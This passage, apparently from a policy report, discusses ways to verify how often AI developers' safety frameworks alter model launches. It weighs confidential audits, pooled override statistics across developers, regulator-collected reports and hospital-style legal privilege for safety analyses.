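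Halden would have to pay for secure storage and the auditor's time, and accept that someone might leak or steal the file. In the United States, sharing a lawyer's advice with an outside auditor can also end the advice's legal privilege, so Halden would have to leave it out of the file. The public would have to trust a finding that it could not check. According to Reuters, companies and evaluators discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make it harder for an auditor to notice that one company's overrides were unusually weak.

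Pooled figures would hide which company made each decision. Suppose six developers each review 20 launches in a year and send their results to a neutral body, which announces that frameworks changed nine of the 120 proposals. Each developer could report its share without revealing a launch date or an internal argument. Pooling also makes a finding of no changes more informative. Finding no changes in one developer's 20 reviews is compatible with a true rate of change of up to about 14%, but finding none in 120 reviews across six similar developers would lower that limit to about 2.5%.

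A combined total would give a company with nine overrides the same credit as one with none. Developers with the best evidence would therefore gain little by taking part, while those with the worst could conceal it. The total would also be misleading unless every developer defined an override the same way. With only two participants, each could work out the other's number by subtracting its own from the total. Rivals that exchange launch plans could also face accusations of collusion under competition law. A regulator could solve some of these problems by requiring reports and collecting them itself, but this would add paperwork and create a new target for hackers.

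Legal protection would encourage people to write honest records. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, US hospitals can report errors to specialist organisations, and courts generally cannot use those reports against them. Patients can still obtain their original medical records. A similar law for AI could protect an analysis that Halden wrote for an auditor, while leaving the original launch plans, test results and emails available to courts.

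This protection would disadvantage people harmed by a model if the protected analysis contained the clearest admission that the company knew of the danger. Companies would also have a reason to label as many documents as possible "safety analysis". A legislature could limit this abuse by excluding from the protection deliberate falsehoods and any document that the company would have written anyway, but judges would then have to decide which documents the company would have written without the law.
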